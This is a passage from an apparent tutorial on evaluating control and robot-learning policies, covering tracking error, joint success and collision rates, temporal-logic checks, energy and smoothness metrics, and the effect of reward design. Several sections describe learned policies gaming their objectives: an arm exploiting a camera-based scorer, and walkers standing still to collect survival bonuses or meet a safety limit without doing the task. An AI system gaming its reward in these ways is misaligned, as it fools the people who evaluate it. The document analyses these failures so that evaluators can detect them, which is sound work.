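In many control tasks, a policy must keep some quantity at a target value, such as a height, a speed or a blood sugar level. Let yₜ be the measured value at step t and y* the target. The error is then eₜ = yₜ − y*. Let N be the number of steps, δ the tolerance, and W a window at the end of the episode, after the system has had time to settle.

| Metric | Formula | Meaning |
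|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | √(Σeₜ² / N) | Typical size of the error, with extra weight on large errors |
| Time in band | Share of steps with abs(eₜ) ≤ δ | How often the error is acceptable |
| Overshoot | Largest error on the far side of the target from the start, or 0 if there is none | How far the system goes past the target |
| Settling time | Earliest t from which abs(eₜ) ≤ δ for the rest of the episode | How long the system takes to arrive for good |
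| Steady-state error | Mean of eₜ over W | Lasting offset from the target |

Suppose a drone has to hover ten metres above the pad, with a tolerance of half a metre. Its height, measured once a second, is

10.1, 10.0, 9.9, 10.0, 13.0, 10.2, 10.0, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1

A gust lifts the aircraft three metres in the fifth of ten readings. The other nine readings are within tolerance, so its time in band is 90%. The squared errors add up to 9.08, of which the gust contributes 9, and the RMSE is √0.908, or 0.95 metres. If the specification allowed an RMSE of half a metre, this flight would fail it despite its high time in band.

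Suppose a second drone hovers steadily at 10.6 metres. Its RMSE is 0.6 metres, which is better than the first drone's, but its time in band is zero. Widening the tolerance to 0.7 metres would raise that to 100%. Which drone is better depends on the surroundings and the task. If there were a bridge two metres above the target height, the first drone would have hit it. If the job were to take photographs that have to line up, the second drone's constant offset could spoil every one.

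Positive and negative errors cancel in the steady-state error, so it can be zero even for a drone that swings two metres above and below its target. The drone's RMSE would show the swings. None of the five metrics measures the energy, time or smoothness of the commands that produced the flight.

### Accurate, but only half the time

Tracking errors can mislead when a policy doesn't finish all its episodes. *FALCON-S* (El Hariry, Lima and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for fixed-wing aircraft and an evaluation with three separate measures. Survival is the share of episodes that reach the time limit without a crash or stall. Acquisition is the share that also reach the target altitude and hold it to within a metre. Accuracy is the RMSE over the settled part of the flight, averaged only over flights that stayed within safe flying conditions, because the researchers consider the tracking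 error of a crashed aircraft meaningless.

Every episode starts 12 to 18 metres above or below the target. If the aircraft started at the target altitude, the test couldn't measure acquisition, and a policy that could only fly level would look competent.

The researchers compared three learned policies with two classical controllers. The table shows both classical controllers and two of the learned policies, labeled by training algorithm (PPO and SAC). The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) calculates its commands from a simplified model of how the aircraft behaves near steady flight. *Model predictive path integral* control (MPPI) simulates many random sequences of commands and averages them, giving more weight to those that perform better in simulation.

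| Aircraft | Controller | Survived | Acquired | Settled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airship V7 | PPO | 100% | 100% | 0.29 m |
| Airship V7 | SAC | 83% | 50% | 3.5 m |
| Airship V7 | LQR | 100% | 100% | Under 0.001 mm |
| Airship V7 | MPPI | 93% | 1% | 30.7 m |
| Volantex Ranger | PPO | 100% | 100% | Under 0.05 m |
| Volantex Ranger | LQR | 50% | 50% | 0.14 mm |
| Volantex Ranger | MPPI | 18% | 0% | 28.1 m |

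On the Volantex Ranger, a small remote-controlled plane, the LQR was the most accurate controller by a factor of about ten, but it crashed or stalled in half of its 50 flights. Its average error of 0.14 millimetres covers only the flights it completed. A reader who saw only that figure would choose the LQR without knowing how often it failed. Evaluators can reasonably exclude failed flights from an average as long as they report how many there were.

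The MPPI controller has the opposite problem on the Airship V7, a prototype designed to fly close to the ground. A survival metric alone would give it almost full credit, yet it acquired the target in only 1% of episodes. After commanded changes of at most 18 metres, it overshot by an average of 41.5 metres. El Hariry and colleagues trace this to its cost function, which covers one second ahead and has no term for vertical speed, so the aircraft builds up a climbing speed that the controller doesn't account for until the aircraft has passed the target. Nearly all of these flights reached the time limit without completing the task, which is a good reason to count timeouts as a separate outcome.

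Overshoot and settling time can also make a policy look good when it often fails to reach the target. On the Airship V7, SAC had the smallest overshoot (0.2 metres, against 0.8 for PPO) and the shortest settling time (6.9 seconds, against 7.8), even though it acquired the target half as often. An aircraft that never reaches its target altitude can't fly past it, and one that never settles has no settling time to include in the average. The researchers say that settling time mostly reflected how fast the commanded altitude changed, so the difference in settling time means little.

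The ranking also changed with the task. When the aircraft had to follow commands for bank angle, climb rate and airspeed, MPPI was the most accurate controller in the manoeuvres where it converged. An evaluator should therefore be careful about calling a controller accurate without naming the task.

### Success without collision

Separate success and collision rates don't show how often a policy succeeds safely. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, tested a robot arm that had to complete tasks near an object it should not disturb, such as a glass. The arm completed the task in 62.93% of episodes and disturbed the object in 65.62%. Based on those two figures alone, the share of episodes in which it completed the task without disturbing the object could be from zero to 34.38%, depending on how many of the disturbances happened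 in successful episodes. The measured share was 29.35%.

Agarwal and Raghunathan then added a filter that alters commands when they would bring the arm too close to the object. Counting the joint outcomes shows what the filter did (the last three rows follow from the published rates by subtraction):

| Outcome | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, no collision | 29.35% | 50.43% |
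| Completed, collision | 33.58% | 10.95% |
| Not completed, no collision | 5.03% | 22.30% |
| Not completed, collision | 32.04% | 16.32% |

The overall completion rate hardly changed, at 61.38% with the filter, but far more of the completed episodes were free of collisions. The share of episodes in which the arm avoided collisions but didn't complete the task (third row) also grew, from 5% to 22%. These episodes count as full successes in the collision rate, so an evaluator who reported only that rate would overstate the filter's benefit.

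Measuring success and safety together can also change which policy looks best. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) evaluated six policies that steer a simulated robot through buildings by following written directions. An episode counted as a success if the robot stopped within three metres of its goal. Depending on the policy, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact with a wall or another obstacle. OmniNav had the highest success rate, at 67.5%, and the highest share of successes with contact. Successes without contact made up 29% of all its episodes, compared with 38% for ETP-R1, whose success rate was three percentage points lower.

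The success rates depended on how the simulator handled contact. By default, a robot that drives into a wall slides along it and keeps making progress. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. The default setting makes the simulator a loose environment of the kind Dharna and colleagues describe.

### Checking the whole trajectory

Requirements about order and duration are easy to state in words and surprisingly easy to get wrong in code. *Signal temporal logic* gives them an exact form. It starts with conditions on measured quantities, such as "the height error is at most 0.5 metres", and combines them with operators that refer to time. Mensah and Kress-Gazit use three that look back over a chosen window:

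- *Historically* A: A held at every step of the window.
- *Once* A: A held at some step of the window.
- A *since* B: B held at some step of the window, and A has held at every step after it.

Each condition also has a *robustness score*, which is positive if the condition holds and negative if it doesn't. For the height condition, the score at each step is 0.5 minus the size of the error. The score for "historically" is the lowest score in the window, because one violation breaks the requirement. For "once", it is the highest score in the window. For "A and B", it is the lower of the two scores.

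Suppose the specification requires the two hovering drones to keep their height error within half a metre for the whole flight. The drone in the gust scores 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5, and the drone at 10.6 metres scores −0.1. Both fail, but the first fails by much more. If the requirement covers only the last three readings, the first drone scores 0.4 and passes, while the second still scores −0.1. The designers therefore have to decide whether the gust matters when they specify which readings the requirement covers.

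Mensah and Kress-Gazit used such specifications to examine policies that had to turn on a stove and put a pot on it. Two policies succeeded in 49 and 50 of 50 attempts. But in 42 and 47 of those successes, the robot pressed the stove button with more than 140 newtons, a limit taken from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. Most of these violations were brief, so the researchers wrote a second rule that required the force to stay below 280 newtons and to drop below 140 within half a second of exceeding it. Only 15 and 12 of the successes broke this rule. Writing the rule after seeing the data is fine for a diagnosis, but an evaluator who wants to report a pass rate should choose the rule before seeing the data.

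Taking the lower of two robustness scores makes little sense if one is in metres and the other in degrees, so the evaluator has to rescale them or report each separately. SPECOLA checks the simulator once per command, so it would miss a force that rises and falls between two checks. It currently works only in simulation, where it can read exact positions and forces. Real sensors are noisy and report at different times.

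### Measure with something the policy was not trained on

A metric can expose reward gaming only if its measuring instrument doesn't share the flaw that the policy exploits. Suppose the drone's satellite positioning is off by a metre. If the policy steers by these readings, and the reward and landing error are both calculated from them, the drone can land on the grass a metre from the pad's centre with a recorded error of zero. Checking the landing position with a tape measure would reveal the error.

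A student report for a university course on reinforcement learning describes training a simulated robot arm to move its gripper to a target. Instead of calculating the distance, the students had an AI model score how close the gripper looked in images from one camera. The arm learned to line up its gripper with the target in the camera's view, often well in front of or behind the target. More than 80% of its final positions were in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. When the students evaluated the arm using the actual distance in the simulator, it reached the target in only 7% of episodes.

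The students had found signs of this flaw before training. When they moved the gripper parallel to the image, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with actual closeness to the target, but the correlation was −0.2 when they moved it towards or away from the camera. An evaluator can run the same test on any learned or camera-based score by moving the system in one direction at a time and comparing the score with a direct measurement.

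In simulation, the exact state is a convenient independent measure. El Hariry and colleagues gave their policies noisy and delayed sensor readings in some tests but calculated every metric from the aircraft's true state. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* takes its success labels from the simulator's contacts and positions and uses them only for evaluation. On a physical robot, the evaluator might use an external tracking system, a scale under the object or a human observer. *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* relies on people to judge whether a real gripper is holding an object securely, because distance and contact are hard to measure automatically.

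An independent instrument can still miss what it is meant to measure. Pham and colleagues compared two ways of detecting contact. The first uses a simulator flag that is set whenever an obstacle shortens the robot's movement. The second, used in some existing software, counts a contact only if the robot barely moves. Robots could slide along walls and keep moving, so the second method classified 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes with flagged contact as clean. For ETP-R1, the share of successes with contact was 41.7% under the first method and 6.4% under the second. The simulator flag catches more contact, but it doesn't record force, so it can't distinguish brushing against a curtain from knocking over a lamp.

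Agarwal and Raghunathan's results also depended on how a collision was defined. Their main criterion counts a collision if the object moves by more than a millimetre in total along the three axes. Of the episodes that met this criterion, 82% of those without the filter included recorded contact between the robot and the object, compared with only 48% of those with the filter. When collisions were defined by contact alone, the filter reduced the collision rate from 53.85% to 13.17%, a larger proportional drop than under the main criterion.

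To fix this, the students trained half of their simulated arms with a second camera angle. The success rate rose to 41%, and the gripper no longer lined up with one camera. But a policy trained with the second camera can learn to satisfy both views, so the evaluator can no longer use that camera as an independent check.

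## Measure efficiency and resource use

Two drones can land on the same spot, equally gently, but use very different amounts of time and energy. Suppose one descends as soon as it reaches the pad and lands 12 seconds into the flight, while the other hovers above the pad until the last moment and lands after 60 seconds. If flying draws 150 watts, the first flight uses 1.8 kilojoules and the second uses 9. Both have the same success rate and landing error, so an evaluator needs to measure time or energy use to tell them apart.

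Every cost metric also misses some shortcuts:

| Metric | A shortcut it exposes | A shortcut it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Completion time | Hovering over the pad until the last step | Dropping onto the pad at full speed |
| Path length | Circling near the pad | Hovering in one place |
| Energy | Racing to the pad at full power and braking hard | Cutting the motors a metre up |
| Control effort | Correcting every small error with maximum thrust | Flying slowly, if the figure is an average per step |
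| Smoothness | Switching the motors rapidly between high and low thrust | Drifting gently and never landing |
| Computation time | Planning for longer than a control step while the simulator waits | Repeating one memorised manoeuvre whatever the wind |

### Time and distance

Completion time is easy to measure but hard to interpret on its own, because 40 seconds may be fast in a hospital and slow in a small flat. Path length has the same problem. Researchers who study indoor navigation therefore compare the route that a robot takes with the shortest possible one. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a metric called *success weighted by path length* (SPL):

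SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route around the obstacles, and pᵢ is the length of the route taken. A robot that always takes the shortest route but reaches its goal only half the time scores 0.5, the same as a robot that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary. Most users would much prefer the second robot, so an evaluator should report the success rate next to the SPL.

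A robot often can't get a perfect score, because finding the shortest route requires a map that it doesn't have. Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good result in a complex, unfamiliar building, and suggested measuring how well people do the same task to find a realistic target. They also recommended supplementary metrics, including the final distance to the goal, the number of collisions, the time the motors run and the energy used. SPL is still widely used, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric.

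*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists several known problems with SPL. It doesn't penalise turning on the spot, so a robot can turn a full circle to look around before every move without lowering its score. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just short of its goal scores zero, the same as one that never moves. SPL is also stricter on short routes. An extra metre lowers the score to 0.67 on a two-metre route but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre route, so SPL values from different buildings aren't comparable.

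The last-second lander exploits the first problem. If it flies straight to the pad and hovers still, its SPL is 1. On a real drone, measurement noise might lower that score, because position readings that jump by two centimetres at every step, ten times a second, add 12 metres to the measured path in a minute. The evaluator should smooth the readings before adding up the distances.

The shortest route may not be the fastest, either. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, compared wheeled robots that had to stop in order to turn with others that could turn while moving. Their simulated robots turned at no more than 10 degrees per second, so a right-angle turn on the spot took nine seconds. A robot that follows a curve keeps moving during that time, but its path is slightly longer. The researchers proposed replacing the two lengths in SPL with times:

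SCT = S · T / max(C, T)

C is the robot's completion time, and T is the shortest time in which a robot with the same speed limits could reach the goal. The estimate of T comes from a planning algorithm that had access to the map.

In 12 runs with a real robot in an apartment, the policy that could turn while moving took 48 seconds on average, compared with 74 for the policy that had to stop to turn. Its route was slightly longer, at 7.0 metres compared with 6.8. The slower policy therefore scored higher on SPL, by 91 to 89 (out of 100), but lower on SCT, by 37 to 57.

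The usual training reward had the same bias as SPL, because it rewarded the robot for shortening the remaining route. When Yokoyama and colleagues phased out that part of the reward, SCT rose from 82 to 89 for one of the simulated robots that could follow curves, and its success rate rose from 93% to 99%. An evaluator who used only SPL would have had little reason to question the reward. However, SCT doesn't measure safety, so it can favour a robot that takes corners too fast.

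### Energy, work and effort

Three quantities often go by the name of energy use. *Electrical energy* is what the battery supplies, and the equivalent for an engine is fuel. *Mechanical work* is the energy that passes between the motors and the moving joints. Evaluators usually add up its absolute value:

W = Σ abs(τ · q̇) Δt

where τ is a joint's torque, q̇ its speed and Δt the length of a step, and the sum covers all joints and steps. *Control effort* depends only on the commands, and is often the sum of their squares. These quantities can diverge. An arm that holds a heavy box in the air does no mechanical work, because its joints aren't moving, but its motors draw current the whole time.

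Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, shows how much the choice of measure matters. Li takes trained walking policies that follow speed and direction commands and adds an *adapter*, a program that adjusts those commands to save effort. The adapter's measure of effort multiplies each policy output by the speed of the corresponding joint. This is only a proxy for energy, because the outputs are not motor torques.

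In 400 simulated episodes with a four-legged robot, the adapter reduced the effort proxy by 10.5%. The success rate was 79.7%, compared with 80.5% without the adapter, so the saving came with no clear gain in success. Li then ran another 48 episodes with each version and recorded the simulated torques:

| Measure | Change with the adapter |
|---|---|
| Effort proxy | −15.2% |
| Mean mechanical power | −16.1% |
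| Total mechanical work | −8.2% |
| Work per metre travelled | −6.3% |
| Completion time | +10.9% |
| Success rate | −2.1 percentage points |

Total work fell by about half as much as the proxy, because the robot took longer to arrive. The proxy is an average over time, so a policy can lower it by making the robot walk more slowly. Li anticipated this and required each adjusted command to preserve at least 90% of the predicted progress. In a test without that rule, the reduction in the proxy grew from 12.2% to 19.6%, but the success rate fell by 3.7 percentage points.

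Li found that a much simpler method, multiplying every command by 0.9, saved more energy than the adapter. Li compared the results by *cost of transport*, which is mechanical work divided by the robot's weight and the distance it travelled, so robots of different sizes can be compared. The cost of transport was 0.767 with the unmodified commands, 0.737 with the adapter and 0.724 with the fixed multiplier. The fixed multiplier was also slightly faster than the adapter, but it succeeded in two fewer episodes out of 96.

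Li also tested whether a learned rule could save energy by choosing the right moments to slow down. The simulator returned the robot to 480 earlier states and tried three speeds from each one. Choosing the best speed with hindsight reduced total work by 5.2%, while a trained selector reduced it by 0.68%. To measure how much of this came from good timing, Li compared the selector with a random mixture that used each speed equally often. The selector used only 0.55% less work. A larger test with more kinds of adjustment covered four combinations of robot and controller. The results were evidence against using a learned selector for two of them and were inconclusive for the other two.

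These results come from one researcher's simulations, and none measures electrical energy. The comparison with a fixed multiplier is still worth copying, since it takes a single line of code and shows whether a learned policy improves on simply slowing the robot down. Li calculates the cost of transport by dividing by path length, so a robot that takes an easy detour can improve its score while using more energy. Dividing by the shortest distance to the goal avoids this.

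### Smoothness

A policy can track its target well while sending erratic commands to the motors. Suppose one drone hovers at a constant 50% thrust, and another switches between 40% and 60% every tenth of a second. If the motors respond instantly, the second drone's height varies by about 2.5 millimetres in each direction. Its control effort, measured as the mean square of the thrust command, is 4% higher. The two drones score nearly the same on tracking and effort, but the constant switching could overheat the second drone's motors or shake its frame.

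The simplest way to detect this is to calculate the mean change in command from one step to the next, which is zero for the first drone and 20 percentage points for the second. However, a drone that changes its thrust by 20 points every tenth step has the same mean change as one that changes it by two points at every step. The *frequency content* of the commands can distinguish them. An evaluator calculates how much of the variation occurs at each frequency and reports the share above some limit, such as the frequency of the fastest movement the task requires. For the alternating drone, all the variation is at five cycles per second. The measure is especially useful if the frame is known to vibrate at a particular frequency.

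Another common measure is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. For positions x recorded every Δt seconds, the jerk at step t is the size of

(xₜ₊₃ − 3xₜ₊₂ + 3xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) / Δt³

averaged over the episode. The recording has to be faster than the commands. Each time the alternating drone changes its thrust, it is back at exactly the same height. A log with one reading per command, taken at the moment of each change, would therefore show a jerk of zero. Sensor noise causes the opposite error, because the formula divides by Δt³ and so magnifies small mistakes in position.

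Jerk depends heavily on speed. A robot that repeats the same movement at half the speed has one eighth of the jerk. Evaluators can therefore compare the jerk of two policies directly only if they take a similar amount of time. Otherwise, the evaluator can multiply the mean jerk by the cube of the duration and divide by the path length, which gives a number that doesn't change with speed.

### What cost metrics add at similar success rates

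In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) tested whether measures of this kind can distinguish policies that succeed about equally often. They evaluated six policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, such as packing a box or lifting a tray. Besides success, they measured time, path length, jerk, collisions, dropped objects and coordination between the arms.

Two of the policies packed the box about equally often. π0.5, a large model that learned from many kinds of robot data before the researchers trained it on these tasks, succeeded in 54% of episodes. ACT, a smaller network trained on one task at a time, succeeded in 48%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But π0.5 moved its grippers 4.6 metres per episode, compared with 1.7 for ACT, and its motion had four times the jerk. When the task was to lift a tray, π0.5 succeeded in 32% of episodes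 and ACT in 26%, and π0.5 again had a longer path (4.8 metres against 1.4) and five times the jerk.

Diffusion Policy and GR00T had similarly low success rates at stacking two blocks, 6% and 4%, but GR00T's arms hit each other or themselves 23.6 times per episode, compared with 2.0 for Diffusion Policy. Over all eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate also had the best value on other metrics in only 34 of 104 comparisons.

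Some of these differences are hard to interpret because the averages include failed episodes. GR00T never packed the box, so its path length and jerk for that task come entirely from failures. ACT had the lowest jerk and the shortest path when stacking blocks, but it failed in 82% of the episodes and may appear efficient partly because its arms did very little.

ACT also had lower jerk than human operators in all eight tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the way learned policies smooth their movements, while people working by remote control make many small corrections, rather than to better control. The policies' slowness probably contributes too, since even the fastest took three to ten times as long as the people.

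Success rate was the most discriminating metric in the study. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each metric separated the policies with the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation across policies divided by the mean. It was at least 1 for success rate in every group of results. However, this statistic favours metrics with a mean close to zero. In the box-packing task, the six success rates have a mean of 20% and a coefficient of 1.1. The corresponding failure rates contain the same information, but their mean is 80%, so their coefficient is only 0.28, which is lower than the 0.41 for jerk. Success rate is still the first thing to report, since a user cares most about whether the box gets packed, but the ranking of the other metrics depends partly on the choice of statistic.

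In the study, three measures of path length (for the gripper's position, its orientation and the joints) had correlations of at least 0.95 with one another, and two measures of jerk had a correlation of 0.96. One metric from each group would therefore give almost as much information as all five.

### Set a reference value

Whether 1.8 kilojoules is a lot for a landing depends on how little energy the same landing could take. Evaluators can answer this by running an optimal or classical controller from the same starting states. Goikoetxea and Palacián (2026), in *GCIMOPT*, use an optimiser that calculates the cheapest trajectory for each start and goal. They then train small neural networks to imitate these trajectories, and report how far each network's cost J exceeds the optimal cost J*:

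δ = 100 × (J − J*) / J*

A value of 20 means that the policy spent 20% more than necessary. The cost combines control effort and time:

J = α ∫ ‖u‖² dt + (1 − α) t_f

where u is the command, t_f is the completion time, and α sets the balance between them. In simulation, the results for networks with different numbers of units per layer were:

| Task | Units per layer | Success rate | Excess cost δ |
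|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in a vertical plane | 32 | 99.8% | 16.9% |
| | 64 | 99.9% | 8.0% |
| | 128 | 99.8% | 5.3% |
| Drone in three dimensions | 32 | 28.0% | 207.4% |
| | 64 | 69.8% | 121.5% |
| | 128 | 97.8% | 60.1% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 32 | 89.8% | 21.1% |
| | 64 | 94.8% | 27.3% |
| | 128 | 94.3% | 29.9% |
| Robot arm reaching a point | 32 | 94.8% | 19.7% |
| | 64 | 98.5% | −0.3% |
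| | 128 | 98.7% | −0.2% |

The three policies for the drone in a vertical plane have almost the same success rate, but the smallest network's excess cost is three times that of the largest. In three dimensions, the largest network reached its goal in nearly 98% of episodes, but its cost was 60% higher than the optimiser's. Someone who saw only the success rate would have thought this policy was close to perfect.

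The excess costs aren't comparable across all four tasks. For both drones, α is 1, so the cost is control effort alone, while the costs for the arm and the cart also include time. A reference that minimises one cost can make a policy look wasteful because its designers wanted something else, so the reference should minimise the quantity the user cares about.

Two of the arm's policies appear to have beaten the optimum. Goikoetxea and Palacián explain that the optimiser had to reach the goal exactly, whereas the policy only had to come within two centimetres, so it was timed over a slightly shorter movement. Giving the reference the same tolerance fixes this. For an unfamiliar system, an evaluator should check the measurement whenever the excess cost is negative. A negative value could also mean that the optimiser missed a better trajectory, or that the policy is exploiting a bug in the simulator.

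For the many systems that are too complicated for an optimiser, a classical controller, such as a linear quadratic regulator, can provide the reference. This controller may not be optimal, but a learned policy that uses more resources needs some other advantage to justify its use.

Computation time should also be compared with a reference, usually the length of a control step. The drone sends commands ten times a second, so each must be calculated within 100 milliseconds. On a laptop, Goikoetxea and Palacián's optimiser took an average of 84 milliseconds to solve the three-dimensional drone problem, while the largest network took 0.015 milliseconds. The optimiser's average is within the limit, but its time varies with the start and the goal, so some commands may arrive too late. An evaluator should report the slowest steps as well as the average, and measure both on the computer that will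 control the drone.

A simulator usually pauses until the policy returns a command, so a policy that takes ten seconds to compute each command is not penalized for the delay. The evaluator can make the delay count by keeping the simulation running and applying the previous command until the new one is ready.

### The trap of averaging over successes

The excess cost δ is defined only for episodes in which the policy reaches its goal, so its average can be misleading. If a policy succeeds only in easy episodes, the average covers only those episodes.

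Suppose an evaluator tests two policies from the same 100 starting states, 60 in calm air and 40 in wind. Policy A lands only in calm air, while policy B always lands:

| | Calm air (60 flights) | Wind (40 flights) | Mean energy per successful flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60 landings, 2.0 kJ each | No landings | 2.00 kJ |
| Policy B | 60 landings, 1.8 kJ each | 40 landings, 3.5 kJ each | 2.48 kJ |

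Policy B uses 10% less energy in the conditions that both policies can handle. Its average energy use is 24% higher only because it also lands in wind.

Including the failed flights makes the comparison more misleading. If policy A uses only 0.4 kilojoules on each flight before crashing in the wind, its average over all 100 flights falls to 1.36 kilojoules, so the crashes improve its score. Dividing each policy's total energy by its number of landings doesn't fully correct this, since policy A still scores better, at 2.27 kilojoules per landing compared with 2.48 for the other policy.

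The remedy is to compare resource use on the episodes that both policies complete, and to report each policy's success rate with the result. In this example, the policy with a 60% success rate used 2.0 kilojoules on the 60 shared flights, and the policy with a 100% success rate used 1.8.

Yokoyama and colleagues used this method for their six simulated robots, recalculating the scores on the 87% of test episodes that all six had completed. Over all episodes, the robot that had to stop to turn and the best of those that could follow curves had almost the same SPL, at 87.9 and 88.1. On the shared episodes, they scored 94.9 and 91.6. The second robot's higher success rate, 98.8% compared with 94.0%, had offset its longer routes in the overall scores.

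The cart and pole results may have the same problem. The smallest network has the lowest excess cost but also the lowest success rate, so its average may leave out the hardest starting positions. Comparing the networks on episodes where they all succeed would show whether the smallest is more efficient.

Shared episodes tend to be the easy ones, which limits what the comparison can show. There are also fewer of them as more policies are compared, and none if any policy always fails. Evaluators with several policies should therefore compare them two at a time and state how many episodes each pair shares. They should also report the resources the stronger policy uses on episodes that only it completes. Policy B's 3.5 kilojoules in wind don't belong in the comparison with policy A, but anyone choosing a battery for the drone will need that figure.

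## Expose policies that score well by avoiding failure

An evaluator who looks mainly at crashes could rank a drone that delivers its parcels below one that hovers beside its pad until time runs out. Avoiding failure in this way often follows directly from the reward, and a short calculation can predict it before anyone runs a flight.

### When waiting earns more than trying

Suppose a policy gets a bonus b for every step it survives, in an episode of at most T steps. If it waits somewhere safe, it collects the bonus until the time limit. If it attempts the task, the episode ends after k steps. The attempt succeeds with probability p and then earns R extra points, while a failed attempt earns nothing extra. Without discounting, the expected returns are

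G(wait) = bT

G(attempt) = bk + pR

so the attempt pays better only if

R > b(T − k) / p

A policy that finishes early gives up the bonus for the remaining steps. If the bonus is 1 point per step and the limit is 1,000 steps, waiting until the limit returns 1,000 points. An attempt that lasts 200 steps and has a 90% chance of earning a 500-point success reward returns 200 + 450 = 650 points on average. Attempting the task would return more than waiting only if the success reward exceeded 800 / 0.9, or about 889 points.

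Better flying wouldn't help, because even a policy that never failed would earn only 700 points. The designers have to change the reward or the episode instead. If they limit the episode to 500 steps, waiting earns 500 points, which is less than the attempt earns. They could also award the rest of the survival bonus after a success. The policy would then lose that bonus only when it fails, and the threshold for R would drop from 889 points to 89. Penalizing failure raises the threshold. If a crash subtracts 1,000 points, R has to exceed 1,000.

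Discounting makes waiting less attractive. If m = T − k is the number of steps given up, the condition becomes

R > b(1 − γᵐ) / ((1 − γ)p)

At γ = 0.99, the threshold in the example falls from 889 points to 111. For the drone that gets 1 point per step near its pad, the threshold is 99 points at γ = 0.99 and 20 points at γ = 0.95, assuming it always lands when it tries. Its landing bonus is 50 points, so it hovers at γ = 0.99 and lands at γ = 0.95.

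### When quitting earns more than trying

Designers who want to discourage waiting often charge a penalty for each step. This can create the opposite fault, because a policy can limit its losses by ending the episode early. Suppose the drone can crash deliberately after ten steps. The table shows the undiscounted returns under three rewards, all with 500 points for success:

| Behaviour | Bonus of 1 per step | Penalty of 1 per step | Penalty of 1 per step and 2,000 per crash |
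|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the time limit | 1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Crash after 10 steps | 10 | −10 | −2,010 |
| Attempt, 10% success | 250 | −150 | −1,950 |
| Attempt, 90% success | 650 | 250 | 50 |

With only the step penalty, a skilled policy gets the highest return by attempting the task. A policy that has barely started to learn gets its highest return by crashing at once, and training may settle on crashing before the policy acquires any skill. The large crash penalty in the last column prevents this, but the unskilled policy then gets its highest return by waiting. An evaluator should therefore calculate returns for unskilled policies as well as skilled ones.

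*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes both faults in a form of imitation learning. A second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. One common formula makes this reward positive at every step, and another makes it negative at every step. Many implementations implicitly assign zero reward after the episode ends. Ending the episode therefore forfeits reward under the positive formula and avoids penalties under the negative one, whatever the expert did.

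In the smallest example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. With the reward values they derive and γ = 0.99, this route returns about 0.77. A route that goes back to the first state once before finishing returns about 1.06, even though the step back earns almost nothing. They also tested the positive reward formula on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. The arm failed to learn from 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly once the training method also estimated a reward for the state after the end of the episode.

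*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two faults *survival bias* and *termination bias*. It also points out that learning a reward for the end state doesn't fully solve the problem if an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. This applies to the drone, whose flight can end on the pad, on the grass or outside the permitted airspace.

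### Robots that learned to stand still

A survival bonus can reward a walking robot for standing still. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained simulated robots on a standard set of movement tasks, four of which gave a bonus for every step without a fall. Their method found policies that stood still for a thousand steps. The researchers suspect that the bonus was meant to help policies that choose commands partly at random, which keep a robot moving anyway. Their own policies always gave the same command in the same state, so the robot could stand perfectly still. The researchers removed the bonus during training and restored it for evaluation.

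Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, varied the size of the bonus for a simulated two-legged walker. They trained with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 points per step, averaged ten runs for each, and tested every policy without the bonus so that the scores were comparable:

| Survival bonus in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The walker falls forward, and rarely discovers a basic gait |
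| 1 | Clearly the highest test score |
| 5 | The walker balances but never steps forward |

Removing the bonus worked for Mania and colleagues but not for Reda and colleagues, who used a different learning algorithm and simulator. An evaluator can't tell from the bonus alone how a trained policy will behave.

The type of command also affects how easily a policy learns to stand still. In some of the experiments by Reda and colleagues, the policy set target joint angles instead of torques, and a simple controller moved the joints to those angles. This made standing still especially easy to learn, because one constant set of angles keeps the robot upright and earns the bonus.

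### Meeting a safety limit without doing the task

A safety constraint can have the same effect as a survival bonus. If total cost must stay below some limit, and a robot incurs cost only by entering dangerous areas or touching things, then a robot that never moves will usually satisfy the constraint as fully as one that does the whole task carefully.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, present a set of simulated tasks that record reward and cost separately. They compared eight safe-learning algorithms with an ordinary one (PPO) that ignores cost. In one task, a four-legged robot has to walk to a series of goals. The table gives the reward as a share of PPO's, and the cost as a share of the permitted limit, for PPO and six of the eight safe-learning algorithms:

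| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 2.28 |
| CPO | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PCPO | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CUP | 0.00 | 0.90 |

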